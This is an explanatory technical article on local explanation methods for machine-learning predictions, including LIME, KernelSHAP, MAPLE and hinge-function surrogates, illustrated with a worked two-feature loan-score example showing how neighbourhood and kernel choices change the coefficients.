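# Local explanations of single model predictions: surrogates, subspaces, reach and stability

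## What it means to explain one prediction locally

A machine-learning model is a function that turns an input, such as the figures on a loan application, into an output, such as a credit score. Training sets the function's internal numbers so that its outputs fit past data, and the resulting function can be too complicated for anyone to read. A local explanation describes how the model behaves at the input whose prediction someone wants to understand, called the *instance*, and in a limited region around it. The explanation replaces the model in that region with something simple, which may be a short linear formula, an if-then rule or, for some neural networks, the exact linear function that the network computes there. Many explanation methods treat the model as a *black box*, which means that they query it for outputs and don't use its internals.

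Much of the demand for explanations of single predictions comes from decisions about individual people. An applicant rejected by a bank has little use for a general account of the bank's scoring system if it leaves her own case unclear. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, list loans, graduate admissions and job interviews among the decisions that automated systems now make, and cite Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which already establishes a right to an explanation. The interpretation of that right is still disputed. A more practical reason to explain predictions one at a time is that an explanation of the whole model would be long.

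### How long a full description gets

Kolmogorov complexity is one measure of description length. It is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that computes a given function. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses it to show that an explanation simpler than the model must differ from the model on at least one input. Suppose an explanation g has a shorter program than the shortest program for the model f. If g agreed with f on every input, g's program would also compute f, which contradicts the assumption that every program for f is longer. The result follows almost directly from the definition, and it doesn't establish where g and f differ or by how much. They could differ on a single input among billions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) had already argued informally that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is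 the complete description of the model.

Rao calculates how long that complete description might be for models whose output changes at most L times as fast as the input moves. If the input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, dividing each axis into m equal parts makes m^d cells, and the description is a table of the model's output at the centre of every cell. No point is further than √d/(2m) from the centre of its cell, so the table is wrong by at most L√d/(2m). With L = 1 and a tolerated error of 0.1, a model with two inputs needs m = 8 and a table of 64 entries. A model with ten inputs needs m = 16 and a table of 16^10 entries, about 1.1 trillion.

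This count is an upper bound. This brute-force description of the model quickly becomes unreadable, but a model with regular structure can have a far shorter one (a linear function of ten inputs takes eleven numbers). However, people usually fail to find such structure in a large neural network. *Explaining Explanations in AI*, a 2018 paper, accepts that a full understanding of the decision criteria may be impossible and leaves open which forms of explanation remain.

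A simple type of model isn't necessarily readable either. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposes a strict test of transparency, under which a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step of the calculation in reasonable time. Linear models with enough features fail this test, as do long rule lists and deep decision trees. But Lipton notes that the size of a tree can grow much faster than the path that any one input takes through it. A full binary tree with twenty levels of yes-or-no tests has 2^20 endpoints, a little over a million, which is too many for a person to read, yet any one applicant passes through only twenty tests. Those tests define a region of the input space where the tree always gives the same answer. Someone who reads the path knows exactly how the model treats this applicant and everyone else in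 that region, but not how it treats anyone outside it.

Most models have no such path, so a method has to construct the region and the description. Rao gives modest support for trying this by proving that, for a fixed limit on complexity, the best achievable worst-case error on a neighbourhood never exceeds that on the whole input space. This is because a description that works everywhere also works nearby. The two errors can be equal, however. A model may be so jagged around the instance that no short description fits even there, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede this for the linear formulas they use.

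### Where the idea comes from

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) considers a classifier that outputs p(x), the probability that input x belongs to the positive class. It defines the explanation of a decision at x0 as the gradient of p at x0, which it calls a local explanation vector. The vector has one number per feature, giving the rate at which the probability would change if that feature increased slightly.

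Lipton treated local explanations as a separate category. He reasoned that a neural network's full mapping may be hard to describe succinctly, so some researchers instead explain what the network depends on locally. He put two techniques in this category, saliency maps and LIME. Saliency maps use gradients to highlight the pixels in an image whose change would most affect the output. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a separate linear model with few terms to the original model's outputs near the instance. A model fitted to imitate another model's outputs is called a *surrogate*. Lipton was wary of local explanations, warning that a saliency map may look very different once a single pixel has moved, whereas the coefficients of a linear model describe a relationship that holds for all inputs.

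Three years later, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) gave the category a definition. The survey reviewed about 400 contributions and sorted the techniques for explaining existing models into six kinds. It defines local explanations as those that work by "segmenting the solution space" and explaining "less complex solution subspaces" that matter for the whole model. The "solution space" is all the inputs the model could receive, together with the outputs it would return, and a "subspace" is a portion of that. For example, a credit model may combine dozens of factors in a tangled way over all applicants, while among applicants with no debts and a steady job its score might rise and fall with income alone. One sentence can describe the model's behaviour for that group, but the description applies only to that group.

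LIME starts from one instance and describes only its surroundings, so the word "segmenting" can mislead by suggesting that LIME divides the whole input space into pieces that fit together. Each run is independent of the others, so two descriptions may overlap and conflict, and large parts of the input space may have no description.

### A region and a function on it

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) formally defines local explanations for a classifier f that assigns each point of a d-dimensional space to one of two classes, +1 or −1. A local explanation of f at x is a pair (R_x, g_x), where R_x is a region containing x and g_x is a classifier on that region. Typically g_x is simple and approximates f on R_x, but the definition requires neither property, so both have to be checked afterwards. For a model that outputs a number, such as a credit score,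 g_x outputs a number too.

Several well-known methods fit this form. Anchors, which produces if-then rules, returns a box around the instance as R_x and a constant answer as g_x. Gradient methods imply a small ball around the instance, usually without a specified radius, and a linear function on it. LIME is similar to the gradient methods, but its surrogate need not use the model's own inputs. For example, a text classifier may operate on embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that stand for words, while its LIME surrogate uses only the presence or absence of each word. Such human-readable features form the *interpretable representation*.

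SHAP, one of the most popular methods for explaining single predictions, is local in the loose sense that it concerns one instance, but it does not clearly supply a pair (R_x, g_x). For each feature, it computes how much the model's average output shifts when that feature is fixed at its value in the instance, then averages this shift over all combinations of the other features. The resulting number, which gives the feature's share in the prediction, is called an *attribution*. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave SHAP out because it is unclear which region its attributions refer to, or which function on that region they describe.

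The usefulness of an explanation depends on the region R_x. If R_x contains only the point x, a constant function equal to f(x) matches the model perfectly, but the reader learns nothing beyond the prediction. If R_x is the entire input space, g_x has to replace f everywhere. A g_x that succeeds could have been used instead of f in the first place. A g_x much simpler than f must fail somewhere, by the argument from program length, and the explanation does not show where. A useful explanation needs a region large enough to include inputs other than x and small enough for a simple function to match the model on it.

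### Local and global

The size of the region also separates local explanations from global ones. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call this the scope of an explanation. Global explanations concern a model's behaviour in general, and local ones concern individual predictions. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) classes attributions as usually local, and rule sets or decision trees extracted from an entire network as global. However, the form of an explanation does not determine its scope. The same ten-line decision tree is a global explanation if it is meant to imitate the network on all inputs and a local one if it is meant to hold only near one applicant.

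Ribeiro and colleagues observe that features that matter globally may not matter near a particular instance, and vice versa, so a surrogate that matches the model locally can be badly wrong elsewhere. They add that global accuracy would imply local accuracy. This is true of worst-case error, since a bound on the error everywhere also bounds the error nearby, but it is false of average error. A surrogate that disagrees with the model on only 1% of inputs may have all its disagreements in one region, and an applicant in that region would get a wrong explanation.

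### Fidelity, coverage, stability and repeatability

*Fidelity* is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's outputs over a stated *neighbourhood*, the region or weighted set of samples used to build or judge the explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg measure its opposite, the local loss, as the probability that g_x(x′) differs from f(x′) for a point x′ drawn from the data distribution restricted to R_x. For numerical outputs they suggest the mean squared difference instead. A fidelity score means very little without its neighbourhood, because a linear formula may track a model almost perfectly within a distance of 0.05 from the instance and poorly within 0.5.

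*Coverage* is the share of the data distribution that falls inside the explanation's region, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call local mass. A rule that spans a huge range of incomes and debts has almost no coverage if hardly any applicants fall in that range. No formula gives the right amount of coverage. A rule that is wrong for 1 in 50 of the cases it covers and covers 0.1% of applicants may suit a person contesting her own refusal, while a regulator might prefer one that is wrong for 1 in 10 and covers 30%. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore treat local mass as a property to report rather than a score to maximise. Local mass also determines how much data an outsider needs to check a provider's explanations.

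*Stability* is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Lipton's remark about moving one pixel is about stability. *Repeatability* is how little the explanation changes when someone runs the method again on the same input. LIME draws random samples around the instance, so two runs can return different weights for the same applicant file. An exact gradient is the same on every run, but it may still be very unstable if the model's slope changes sharply between one applicant and a near-identical one.

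A lack of repeatability is always a defect of the method, and more samples will often reduce it. Instability is harder to judge, because if the model really does treat two similar applicants by different formulas, a faithful explanation has to change between them. A method that smoothed the change away would be more stable but less faithful. Even an explanation that does well on all these measures may not be useful. Günther and colleagues point out that an algorithm could satisfy the usual requirements of faithfulness and stability by returning trivialities, correct statements that add nothing to what the recipient already knew about the model.

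### A loan score with two inputs

With a large model it is rarely possible to compare an explanation with the whole truth, because nobody can write the model down. A toy model makes the comparison possible. Let x1 and x2 be two facts about a loan applicant, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so that every applicant is a point in the unit square. The lender computes the score

f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + max(0, x1 − x2)

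where max(0, a) equals a when a is positive and 0 otherwise. The lender approves the loan when f is at least 0.5. Take the applicant at (0.8, 0.6) as the instance. The first term is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4 and the second is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the score is 0.6 and the lender approves.

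## Fitting a linear model around one prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a prediction by changing the instance many times, recording the model's output after each change and fitting a short linear formula to the results. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME treats the model as a black box that returns a number. For a classifier, that number is the probability of one class, so each class needs a separate explanation.

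### From an instance to a short list of weights

LIME first translates the instance x into the interpretable representation, a list x′ with a 1 for every human-readable part. The parts are the distinct words in a text, or superpixels (patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours) in an image. LIME creates each variant z′ by changing some of the ones to zeros, and each zero deletes a word or greys out a patch. The model can't take z′ as input, so LIME converts each z′ back into a text or image z before querying the model.

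To make one variant, LIME picks at random how many parts to keep and then which ones. It does this N times, stores the model's output f(z) for each variant and gives the variant a weight

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance (cosine distance for texts, ordinary Euclidean distance for images) and σ is the *kernel width*. A variant at distance σ from the instance gets a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ gets only 0.02, so the kernel width largely determines the size of the neighbourhood.

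The explanation is the surrogate that solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

G is the family of permitted surrogates, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complex g is. The surrogate can be a decision tree or a rule list, but Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models, g(z′) = w · z′. Their L is the weighted squared error, the sum over all variants of π_x(z)(f(z) − g(z′))². Their Ω is zero for a model with at most K non-zero weights and infinite otherwise, so K is a hard limit on the length of the explanation.

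Finding the best K features exactly would mean comparing every possible choice of K, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 words from 100. LIME approximates this search with the Lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. It starts with a penalty large enough to keep every weight at zero, then lowers it until K features have non-zero weights. LIME then discards the Lasso's weights and refits the K features by weighted least squares, because the penalty also shrinks their weights towards zero.

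The running time depends mainly on how long the model takes to make a prediction. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using N = 5,000, took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took about ten minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. For one post, the explanation gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

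### The loan score on four samples

LIME encodes each feature as on or off, so we have to define what "off" means. In text it can mean deleting a word, but a loan application has no equivalent. Suppose removing a feature sets it to 0.5, the middle of its scale. The applicant at (0.8, 0.6) then has only four variants, so we can use all of them instead of sampling at random.

| Features kept | Application | Score | Weight |
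|---|---|---|---|
| both | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 | 1 |
| only x1 | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| only x2 | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| neither | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 |

The weight halves with each removed feature. The exponential kernel produces exactly these weights if D² is the number of removed features and σ is about 1.2. Weighted least squares, with a constant term, gives

g(z′) = 0.044 + 0.533 z1 + 0.033 z2

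The surrogate returns 0.611 at the instance, where the model returns 0.6. A small error is unavoidable because a linear formula has only one coefficient for x2, while the effect of removing x2 depends on x1. Removing x2 leaves the model's score unchanged if x1 is kept and lowers it by 0.1 if x1 has already been removed. The regression averages these two effects, giving twice as much weight to the one with x1 kept, so the coefficient is (2 × 0 + 0.1)/3 = 0.033. For x1, the effects are 0.5 with x2 kept and 0.6 with x2 removed, and the same weighting gives 0.533.

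Near (0.8, 0.6), both terms of the model's score are positive and their sum simplifies to 2x1 − 1. Since x2 cancels out, raising an applicant's x2 from 0.6 to 0.61 would not change her score. The coefficient of 0.033 for x2 comes entirely from the two variants with x1 = 0.5, where the second term is zero and doesn't cancel the effect of x2 on the first. The coefficient for x1 estimates the effect of moving x1 from 0.5 to 0.8, rather than a slope. A slope of 2 over that distance would give 0.6.

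A fidelity score doesn't reveal this problem. The surrogate accounts for 99% of the variance in the model's outputs over the four weighted samples, even though it includes an effect of x2 that doesn't exist near the instance. With K = 1, the Lasso would keep only x1, and the refitted formula 0.067 + 0.533 z1 returns exactly 0.6 at the instance, so the shorter explanation is better here.

The coefficients also depend on the value that replaces a removed feature. If that value is 0 instead of 0.5, the four scores become 0.6, 0.8, 0 and 0, and the same weights give coefficients of 0.667 and −0.133. The applicant would now conclude that her second feature counted against her. Both explanations summarise their own samples fairly well, so a reader can't interpret the sign of a coefficient without knowing the replacement value.

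### The recall test of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on two kinds of model that people can read, sparse logistic regression and decision trees, so that they would know the right answers in advance. They trained the models so that no prediction used more than ten features. The models classified reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative. Each category had 2,000 reviews, with 400 held back for testing. LIME drew 15,000 samples for each test review and named ten words. The researchers measured recall, the share of the words the model used that LIME named.

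LIME's average recall was above 90% for both models on both sets of reviews. Another method repeatedly removed the word that contributed most to the predicted class until the prediction changed. It did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect. A third method, which approximated the whole classifier with a smooth function and took its gradient, also had low recall.

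This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words under favourable conditions. Both models took words as their inputs, so the interpretable representation could express everything they used. Recall also ignores the weights, so a list of the right ten words with every sign reversed would score 100%. If a model used only four words, the six wrong ones in LIME's list of ten would not lower its score. The test doesn't show how LIME performs on the models that people want explained, whose true features nobody can list.

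Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits of their method. First, the interpretable representation can't express some behaviour. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro" responds to a colour cast over the whole image, which a list of present and absent patches can't describe. Second, a model can be so jagged, like the one in the previous section, that no short linear formula fits it even near the instance. They suggest measuring the surrogate's error on the samples and showing it to the user. This would catch a poor fit, but it wouldn't have caught the spurious effect of x2 in the loan example.

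### The same regression with Shapley weights

LIME's kernel is a reasonable guess, but nothing in the method shows that it is the correct one. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) found weights with a stronger justification in cooperative game theory. A Shapley value is a player's fair share of what a team earns. Here, the features are the players and the prediction is what they earn.

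Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S keep the instance's values and the others are unknown. With M features in total, the attribution of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The first is the share of all M! orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The attribution is therefore the average change that feature i makes when features join one at a time in random order.

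Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only additive attribution with three properties. First, the attributions and a base value must add up to the prediction (local accuracy). Second, a feature missing from the instance must get zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall. LIME's regression generally violates the first property, the third or both. In the loan example, its surrogate gave 0.611 instead of 0.6.

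Computing the formula directly means evaluating v for all 2^M sets. KernelSHAP instead obtains the same numbers from LIME's regression, without a penalty for complexity, by giving each variant with k features kept the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The weight is infinite when k = 0 or k = M, which forces the surrogate to agree with the model when every feature is missing and again at the instance itself. When M is large, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of the variants. In tests on two decision trees, it needed fewer model queries than earlier sampling methods for Shapley values to reach a given accuracy.

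For the loan applicant, the reference point (0.5, 0.5) supplies the values of missing features. The constraints fix the constant at 0 and make φ1 + φ2 = 0.6. The two remaining variants have equal weight and scores of 0.6 and 0.1. These scores add up to 0.7, which is 0.1 too much, so least squares subtracts 0.05 from each, giving φ1 = 0.55 and φ2 = 0.05. The Shapley formula gives the same result by averaging each feature's contribution over the two orderings. For example, x2 adds 0.1 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, which averages to 0.05.

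These attributions are close to LIME's 0.533 and 0.033, but with more features the two kernels weight variants very differently. LIME's weight keeps falling as more features disappear. KernelSHAP's weight is symmetric in the number of features kept, so a variant that keeps only one feature counts as much as one that loses only one. With ten features, the weight is 0.1 for a variant that has lost one feature, 0.0014 for one that has lost five, and 0.1 again for one that has lost nine.

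SHAP's attributions can differ greatly from the model's local behaviour, as one of Lundberg and Lee's experiments shows. They described a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 when the patient has both and 0 with neither. They asked people to divide the score of 2 between the two symptoms, and the answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. The Shapley value of each symptom is +1, yet curing either one would raise this patient's score from 2 to 5. The regression with LIME's halving weights gives each symptom −0.33, which correctly indicates that removing either one would raise the score. The experiment tested how people divide credit for a total, which is a different question from what happens when one symptom changes.

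### A sign that changes with the background

Using the single reference point (0.5, 0.5) was a simplification. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. If the features are independent, this is the model's average output over a background population, with the features in S held fixed. If the model is also linear, one query with the other features set to their averages gives the same value. Suppose applicants are spread evenly over the unit square, so the two features are independent and the average applicant is (0.5, 0.5). Then the single reference point and the full background give different values only because the score isn't linear.

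That difference is large. The score at the average applicant is 0, whereas the average score is 1/3. Fixing x1 at 0.8 and averaging over x2 gives 0.64, and fixing x2 at 0.6 and averaging over x1 gives 0.26. The attributions become

φ1 = ½(0.64 − 0.333) + ½(0.6 − 0.26) = 0.323
φ2 = ½(0.26 − 0.333) + ½(0.6 − 0.64) = −0.057

and they add up to 0.267, the gap between this applicant's 0.6 and the average of 0.333. The attribution of x2 has changed from 0.05 to −0.057, although the model and the applicant are the same.

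This happens because the score rises at both extremes of x2. With x1 fixed at 0.8, the score is 0.6 for every x2 between 0.2 and 0.8, and it climbs towards 0.8 on either side of that range. A middling x2 therefore gives the lowest possible score for this x1. Compared with the whole population, an x2 of 0.6 slightly lowers the score, so φ2 is negative. It has no effect or raises the score slightly when the comparison is with an x2 of 0.5 alone.

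In the comparisons that keep x1 at 0.8, only applicants with x2 under 0.2 or over 0.8 push φ2 below zero, and none of them has an x2 close to 0.6. It is therefore doubtful that Shapley values describe a local region at all, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg left SHAP out of their definition of local explanations for a related reason. Lundberg and Lee do call their method local, but they mean that it explains one prediction, and they measure closeness by how many on/off switches agree. The attributions do explain why this applicant scored 0.6 when the average is 0.333, but they would mislead her if she used them to decide what to change, since lowering x2 a little would not raise her score.

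### What LIME's coefficients converge to

The loan example simplified how LIME removes a feature. For tables of numbers, LIME's standard implementation, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed mathematically in *Explaining the Explainer*, divides each feature's range into bins, by default at the quartiles of the training data. To make a sample, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from that bin. It then codes the feature as 1 if the value is in the same bin as the instance's value and 0 otherwise. A coefficient therefore describes the effect of being in the instance's bin rather than in any other.

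Their theorem concerns a linear model, f(x) = a1x1 + … + adxd + b. It assumes that the samples follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction and that the bins are that distribution's own quantiles. The weights fall exponentially with squared distance from the instance in the original input space, and the regression has no penalty and no feature selection. As the number of samples grows, the coefficient of feature j approaches

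β_j = −a_j θ_j / (α_j (1 − α_j))

Here α_j is the share of the total weight in the instance's bin, and θ_j depends on where the edges of that bin lie relative to the weighted samples. The expression equals a_j times the difference between the weighted mean of feature j inside the instance's bin and the weighted mean outside it.

For a linear model f, LIME's coefficient for feature j is proportional to a_j, the partial derivative of f with respect to that feature. A feature with no effect on f therefore gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. But the constant of proportionality differs between features. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on f(x) = 10x1 − 10x2, with eight further features that had no effect, and the theoretical coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. The two features have equally large effects on f, yet a bar chart of the explanation would show one as nearly three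 times as important as the other. The researchers advise against relying much on the size of the coefficients.

A simpler case shows where such differences come from. Suppose a model has slope 2 in x1, x1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and all samples have equal weight. For an applicant in the top quarter, the bin has a mean of 0.875 and the rest have a mean of 0.375, so the coefficient is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For an applicant in the third quarter, the means are 0.625 and 0.458, and the coefficient is 0.33. For one in the bottom quarter, it is −1. The model treats x1 the same way for all three. The negative coefficient can reasonably be read as saying that being in the lowest quarter lowers the score, but it doesn't mean that raising x1 would lower the score.

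The two means can also be equal, in which case the explanation omits a feature that matters. In the same experiment, Garreau and von Luxburg changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, and the second feature's coefficient fell to zero while the first feature's did not. They also prove that the surrogate's prediction at the instance generally differs from the model's, however many samples LIME draws. These problems occur even though the model is linear. Binning causes them, because on/off codes can't express where a value lies within its bin.

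The theorem guarantees nothing for non-linear models. But Garreau and von Luxburg fitted a smooth non-linear model to data on Boston house prices, and with a kernel width of 1, the surrogate's coefficients roughly matched the formula with the model's local slopes in place of a_j.

Later work covered the other two kinds of data. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, note that the released code fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which penalises squared weights. They argue that the penalty barely matters with 5,000 samples and a few dozen words. For any bounded model, the coefficients approach a fixed limit as the number of samples grows. They also consider models that are linear in TF-IDF scores, which are high for words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. For these models, a word's coefficient is approximately its weight in the model times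 its score in the document.

The limit is also additive, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. We can therefore explain each term of the loan score separately. On the four samples, the first term, max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), has coefficients of 0.3 for x1 and 0.1 for x2. The second, max(0, x1 − x2), has coefficients of 0.233 and −0.067. The sums are 0.533 and 0.033, so the coefficient of x2 is small because two larger effects partly cancel.

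Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) derive the corresponding limit for images in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*. The default code switches off each superpixel with probability ½ by filling it with its average colour. With a very wide kernel, a superpixel's coefficient is twice the difference between the model's average output when that superpixel is present and its average output overall. If a detector returns 1 when every pixel of a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise, and the shape is spread over p superpixels, each of them gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). With four superpixels that is 0.125 each, although switching off any one of them would take the output from 1 to 0. A superpixel of nearly uniform colour can get a coefficient close to zero even if the model depends on it, because filling it with its average colour hardly changes the image.

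### Surrogates that are not a single linear fit

MAPLE, an early alternative introduced in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018), keeps the linear formula but changes which points count as neighbours. It trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on the outputs of the model being explained. Each tree sorts the training points into groups called leaves. In each tree, the points that share a leaf with the instance divide one unit of weight equally, and MAPLE averages these weights over all the trees. It then fits a weighted linear regression using the features that were most useful in the forest. Trees tend to split where the output changes quickly, so the neighbourhood is narrower there.

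To compare MAPLE with LIME, Plumb and colleagues drew new points around each test instance and measured how well each surrogate predicted the model's outputs there. Testing only at the instance would show little, because a constant equal to the model's prediction would have zero error. The model was a support vector regression, the features had a standard deviation of 1, and the new points had a spread of 0.1. MAPLE had the lower error on seven of eight datasets, but its advantage varied. Its error was 0.206 against LIME's 0.366 on housing data, and 0.304 against 0.326 on music data. LIME had the lower error on the eighth, a crime dataset, but the difference was not statistically significant.

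With a spread of 0.25, MAPLE was significantly better on four datasets and LIME was significantly better on the three with the most features (70, 103 and 103). Plumb and colleagues reasonably argue that 0.25 is too wide to count as local with so many features, but the ranking of the two methods then depends on the neighbourhood used to test them.

MAPLE's weights can also reveal a feature that causes a sudden jump in the model's output. The trees all split at the jump, so the influential training points for a nearby instance lie on one side of it instead of around it. A linear surrogate may give the feature a coefficient of zero there, because the output is flat on the instance's side of the jump, but the lopsided weights show that the feature matters.

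More recent methods use a nonlinear surrogate. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) first fit an ordinary decision tree to LIME's weighted samples. They then convert it into a small neural network with the same structure, replacing each yes-or-no test with a smooth transition, and adjust all the tests together to reduce the weighted error. They explained a neural network with four hidden layers and measured fidelity as R², the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces over samples near the instance.

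The new surrogate, a neural tree, had the highest fidelity on seven of eight datasets. On California housing data, R² rose from 0.297 with a linear surrogate to 0.960, but an ordinary decision tree already reached 0.890, so most of the gain came from using a nonlinear surrogate. On digit images, R² rose from 0.243 to 0.577, which leaves over 40% of the variance unexplained. The exception was a second housing dataset, from Ames, Iowa, where the linear surrogate scored 0.865 and the neural tree 0.713.

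Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also repeated each explanation with fresh random samples and measured the average similarity of the results. They call this stability, but it measures repeatability, because the instance stays the same. The average similarity fell from 0.980 to 0.816 on the digits and from 0.999 to 0.973 on the California data. They suggest that this variation may even help by raising the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That seems doubtful for someone who receives a single explanation and can't tell whether it is one of the better ones.

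In *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (December 2025), Shrestha, Dubey and Liu changed both the surrogate and the sampling. Their surrogate is a sum of hinge functions such as max(0, x1 − t), which are flat on one side of a threshold t and rise in a straight line on the other. Their method, HF-LIME, draws its samples directly from a ball around the instance instead of sampling widely and giving distant points a low weight. They tested it on five datasets, three types of model and six kernel widths, and evaluated each surrogate on 50,000 sampled points.

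On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. An older method called LEMON, which uses the same sampling as HF-LIME but an ordinary linear surrogate, cut LIME's error by 47%, and HF-LIME's error was 32% below LEMON's. If LIME's error is 100, better sampling alone reduces it to about 53, and adding the hinges reduces it to about 36. HF-LIME did not always beat LEMON, however. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, at LIME's default kernel width, HF-LIME's error was 0.287, compared with 0.228 for LEMON and 0.985 for LIME.

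Hinges can improve the fit only if the score bends within the neighbourhood. Around the loan applicant, the score is 2x1 − 1 in any circle too small to reach the line x1 = x2, so a linear model on the raw inputs would fit it perfectly there. In a larger circle, hinges on x1 and x2 would improve the fit but not make it exact, because the score bends along the diagonal lines x1 = x2 and x1 + x2 = 1.

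A bent surrogate is also harder to report. Fidelity is measured for the whole surrogate, including its thresholds, but users usually receive one number per feature. HF-LIME takes the coefficient of each hinge as its contribution and combines the hinges that involve the same feature. Suppose a surrogate contains 2 × max(0, x1 − 0.5) and 3 × max(0, x1 − 0.9). At x1 = 0.8 only the first hinge is active, so the slope is 2, but adding the coefficients would give 5.

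## Choosing the neighbourhood and sampling it

Every surrogate in the previous section approximates the model on a set of samples, and a different set can give a different explanation of the same prediction. The score is exactly 2x1 − 1 within 0.14 of the loan applicant at (0.8, 0.6), so a linear fit to samples from that circle has slopes of 2 for x1 and 0 for x2. A wider circle crosses the line x1 = x2 and includes applicants whose scores follow another formula. The table gives the slopes from unweighted least squares on x1 and x2, with unlimited samples.

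| Samples used for the fit | Slope for x1 | Slope for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle of radius 0.14 around the applicant | 2 | 0 |
| Circle of radius 0.2 | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| Normal distribution around her, standard deviation 0.1 | 1.92 | 0.08 |
| Normal distribution, standard deviation 0.2 | 1.68 | 0.16 |
| Whole unit square, evenly | 1 | 0 |

The slope for x1 falls by half as the neighbourhood grows. The slope for x2 rises at first, then returns to 0 when the neighbourhood covers the whole square, because a higher x2 raises some applicants' scores and lowers others', and these effects cancel.

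If the applicant raised x1 from 0.8 to 0.9, her score would rise by 0.2. The fit over the whole square, x1 − 1/6, predicts a rise of only 0.1. This fit still accounts for 86% of the variance in scores over the square, so someone who saw only its R² would have no reason to suspect that it predicts half the actual rise for this applicant.

### Explanation methods as fits over different neighbourhoods

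Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and several that use gradients, all fit a simple function to the model over a neighbourhood. They differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. Two methods can therefore disagree about an instance even when each describes its own neighbourhood correctly.

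They also proved that no single method is best for all neighbourhoods. For the loan score, the formula 2x1 − 1 is exact within 0.14 of the applicant, but its mean squared error over the whole square is 0.208, more than twice the error from giving everyone the average score (0.097). The formula x1 − 1/6 is the best linear fit to the whole square, but it accounts for only 69% of the variance within 0.14 of the applicant. One formula could work for both neighbourhoods only if the model were linear.

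*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) puts LIME and five other methods in a similar common form. One of them, SmoothGrad, adds normally distributed noise to the input many times and averages the model's gradients. This is equivalent to an unweighted linear fit to the noisy inputs, so the table's rows for normal distributions also give SmoothGrad's results. As the noise shrinks to zero, SmoothGrad approaches the plain gradient, which is (2, 0) here. A user who prefers SmoothGrad to the gradient is therefore choosing a larger neighbourhood, perhaps without realising it.

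The radius of the neighbourhood depends on the number of inputs as well as the width of the noise. With D inputs and a standard deviation of σ in each, a typical sample is about σ√D from the instance, so for 100 inputs and σ = 0.1 the distance is about 1. In tests on images, Tan and colleagues found that fidelity tended to peak at a radius larger than σ, and they recommend choosing the distribution to suit the radius the user cares about.

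### What the kernel width changes

For numerical tables, LIME samples from every bin of every feature, so only the kernel makes the explanation local. The kernel gives less weight to samples whose bins differ from the instance's. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) extended their earlier analysis to this default procedure and to non-linear models, and found that the sign of a coefficient can change with the kernel width.

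This happens because a coefficient averages a feature's effect over the other features' bins, and the kernel sets how much weight the bins other than the instance's get. Suppose moving the first feature into the instance's bin raises the output by 0.2 when the second feature is also in the instance's bin, and lowers it by 0.1 when the second feature is in any of its three other bins. If a sample with a different second bin gets a fraction w of the full weight, the first feature's coefficient is (0.2 − 0.3w)/(1 + 3w). It is positive for a narrow kernel, with w below 2/3, and negative for a wider one.

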